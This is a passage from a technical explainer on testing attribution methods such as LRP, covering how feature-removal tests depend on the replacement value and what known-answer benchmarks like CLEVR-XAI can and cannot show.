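Researchers mostly choose between rules with feature-removal tests. The linear unit from the k-means example, $16 - 8x_2$, shows how directly the results depend on the replacement value. At $x_2 = 1$ its output is 8. Replacing $x_2$ with 0 raises the output to 16, while replacing it with the midpoint value of 2 lowers it to 0. In general, replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output of a linear unit by

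$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i),$$

which is exactly the feature's LRP score with $r$ as the reference point. A test that inserts zeros therefore favours the origin, and a test that inserts midpoints favours the midpoint. Neither can show which reference point is better, because choosing the replacement already decides the question.

Filling in removed features with a density model avoids relying on a single fixed value, but the results depend on the density model. Tuning a rule also risks circularity. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* reports that the gamma setting of each layer can strongly affect several measures of quality, so an extensive search may find settings that fit the measure better than they fit the model.

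Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that such tests could show whether a bad result came from unnatural inputs, a badly behaved model or a faulty explanation. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to rule out unnatural inputs as a cause by retraining the model after each round of removals. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than random in that test, so it did not show which of the two loses information from later layers. Retraining would be even harder to interpret for clustering, because the new model may form different clusters.

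*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of explanation methods to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the reference point or the method of altering inputs. For a neuralized model, these choices would also include the score, the network and the stiffness.

### Tests with known answers

When the correct relevance is known, an explanation can be tested without choosing a replacement value. In the arithmetic task for LSTMs, some product rules gave relevance to the wrong numbers. In VGG-19 with the cancelling layer, the positive-only rule gave relevance to a disconnected region, where the correct relevance is zero. In k-means, a feature with the same value in all the centroids should also receive zero relevance, which rules out the distance network with the positive-only rule and its score of 0.8.

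However, many options can pass such checks. The origin and the midpoint both assign zero to the irrelevant feature but give the other feature different signs. Artificial tasks may also be simpler than the problems that people want to explain. *Do Explanations Explain* (2022) tries to narrow this gap by using a trained network to generate input features with a chosen effect on its output, then checking whether explanations reflect that effect.

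A heatmap can also highlight the right objects without reflecting the answer it is meant to explain. In CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, a network answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and relevance should fall on the objects the question is about. The positive-only rule did particularly well. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but the heatmap looked the same when they explained a wrong answer to the same question.

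The network combines the question with every pair of image locations before its final layers, so the objects the question refers to already stand out in the activations. The rule can therefore mark them without using the layers that choose the answer. If someone retrained those layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would not show the change.

Adding an explanation of a wrong answer to any known-answer test takes little extra work, and the same check can be done in clustering. In the k-means example, the score for belonging to the rival cluster is −8. The midpoint rule then gives the second feature −8 instead of 8, so the explanation changes with the cluster, as it should.
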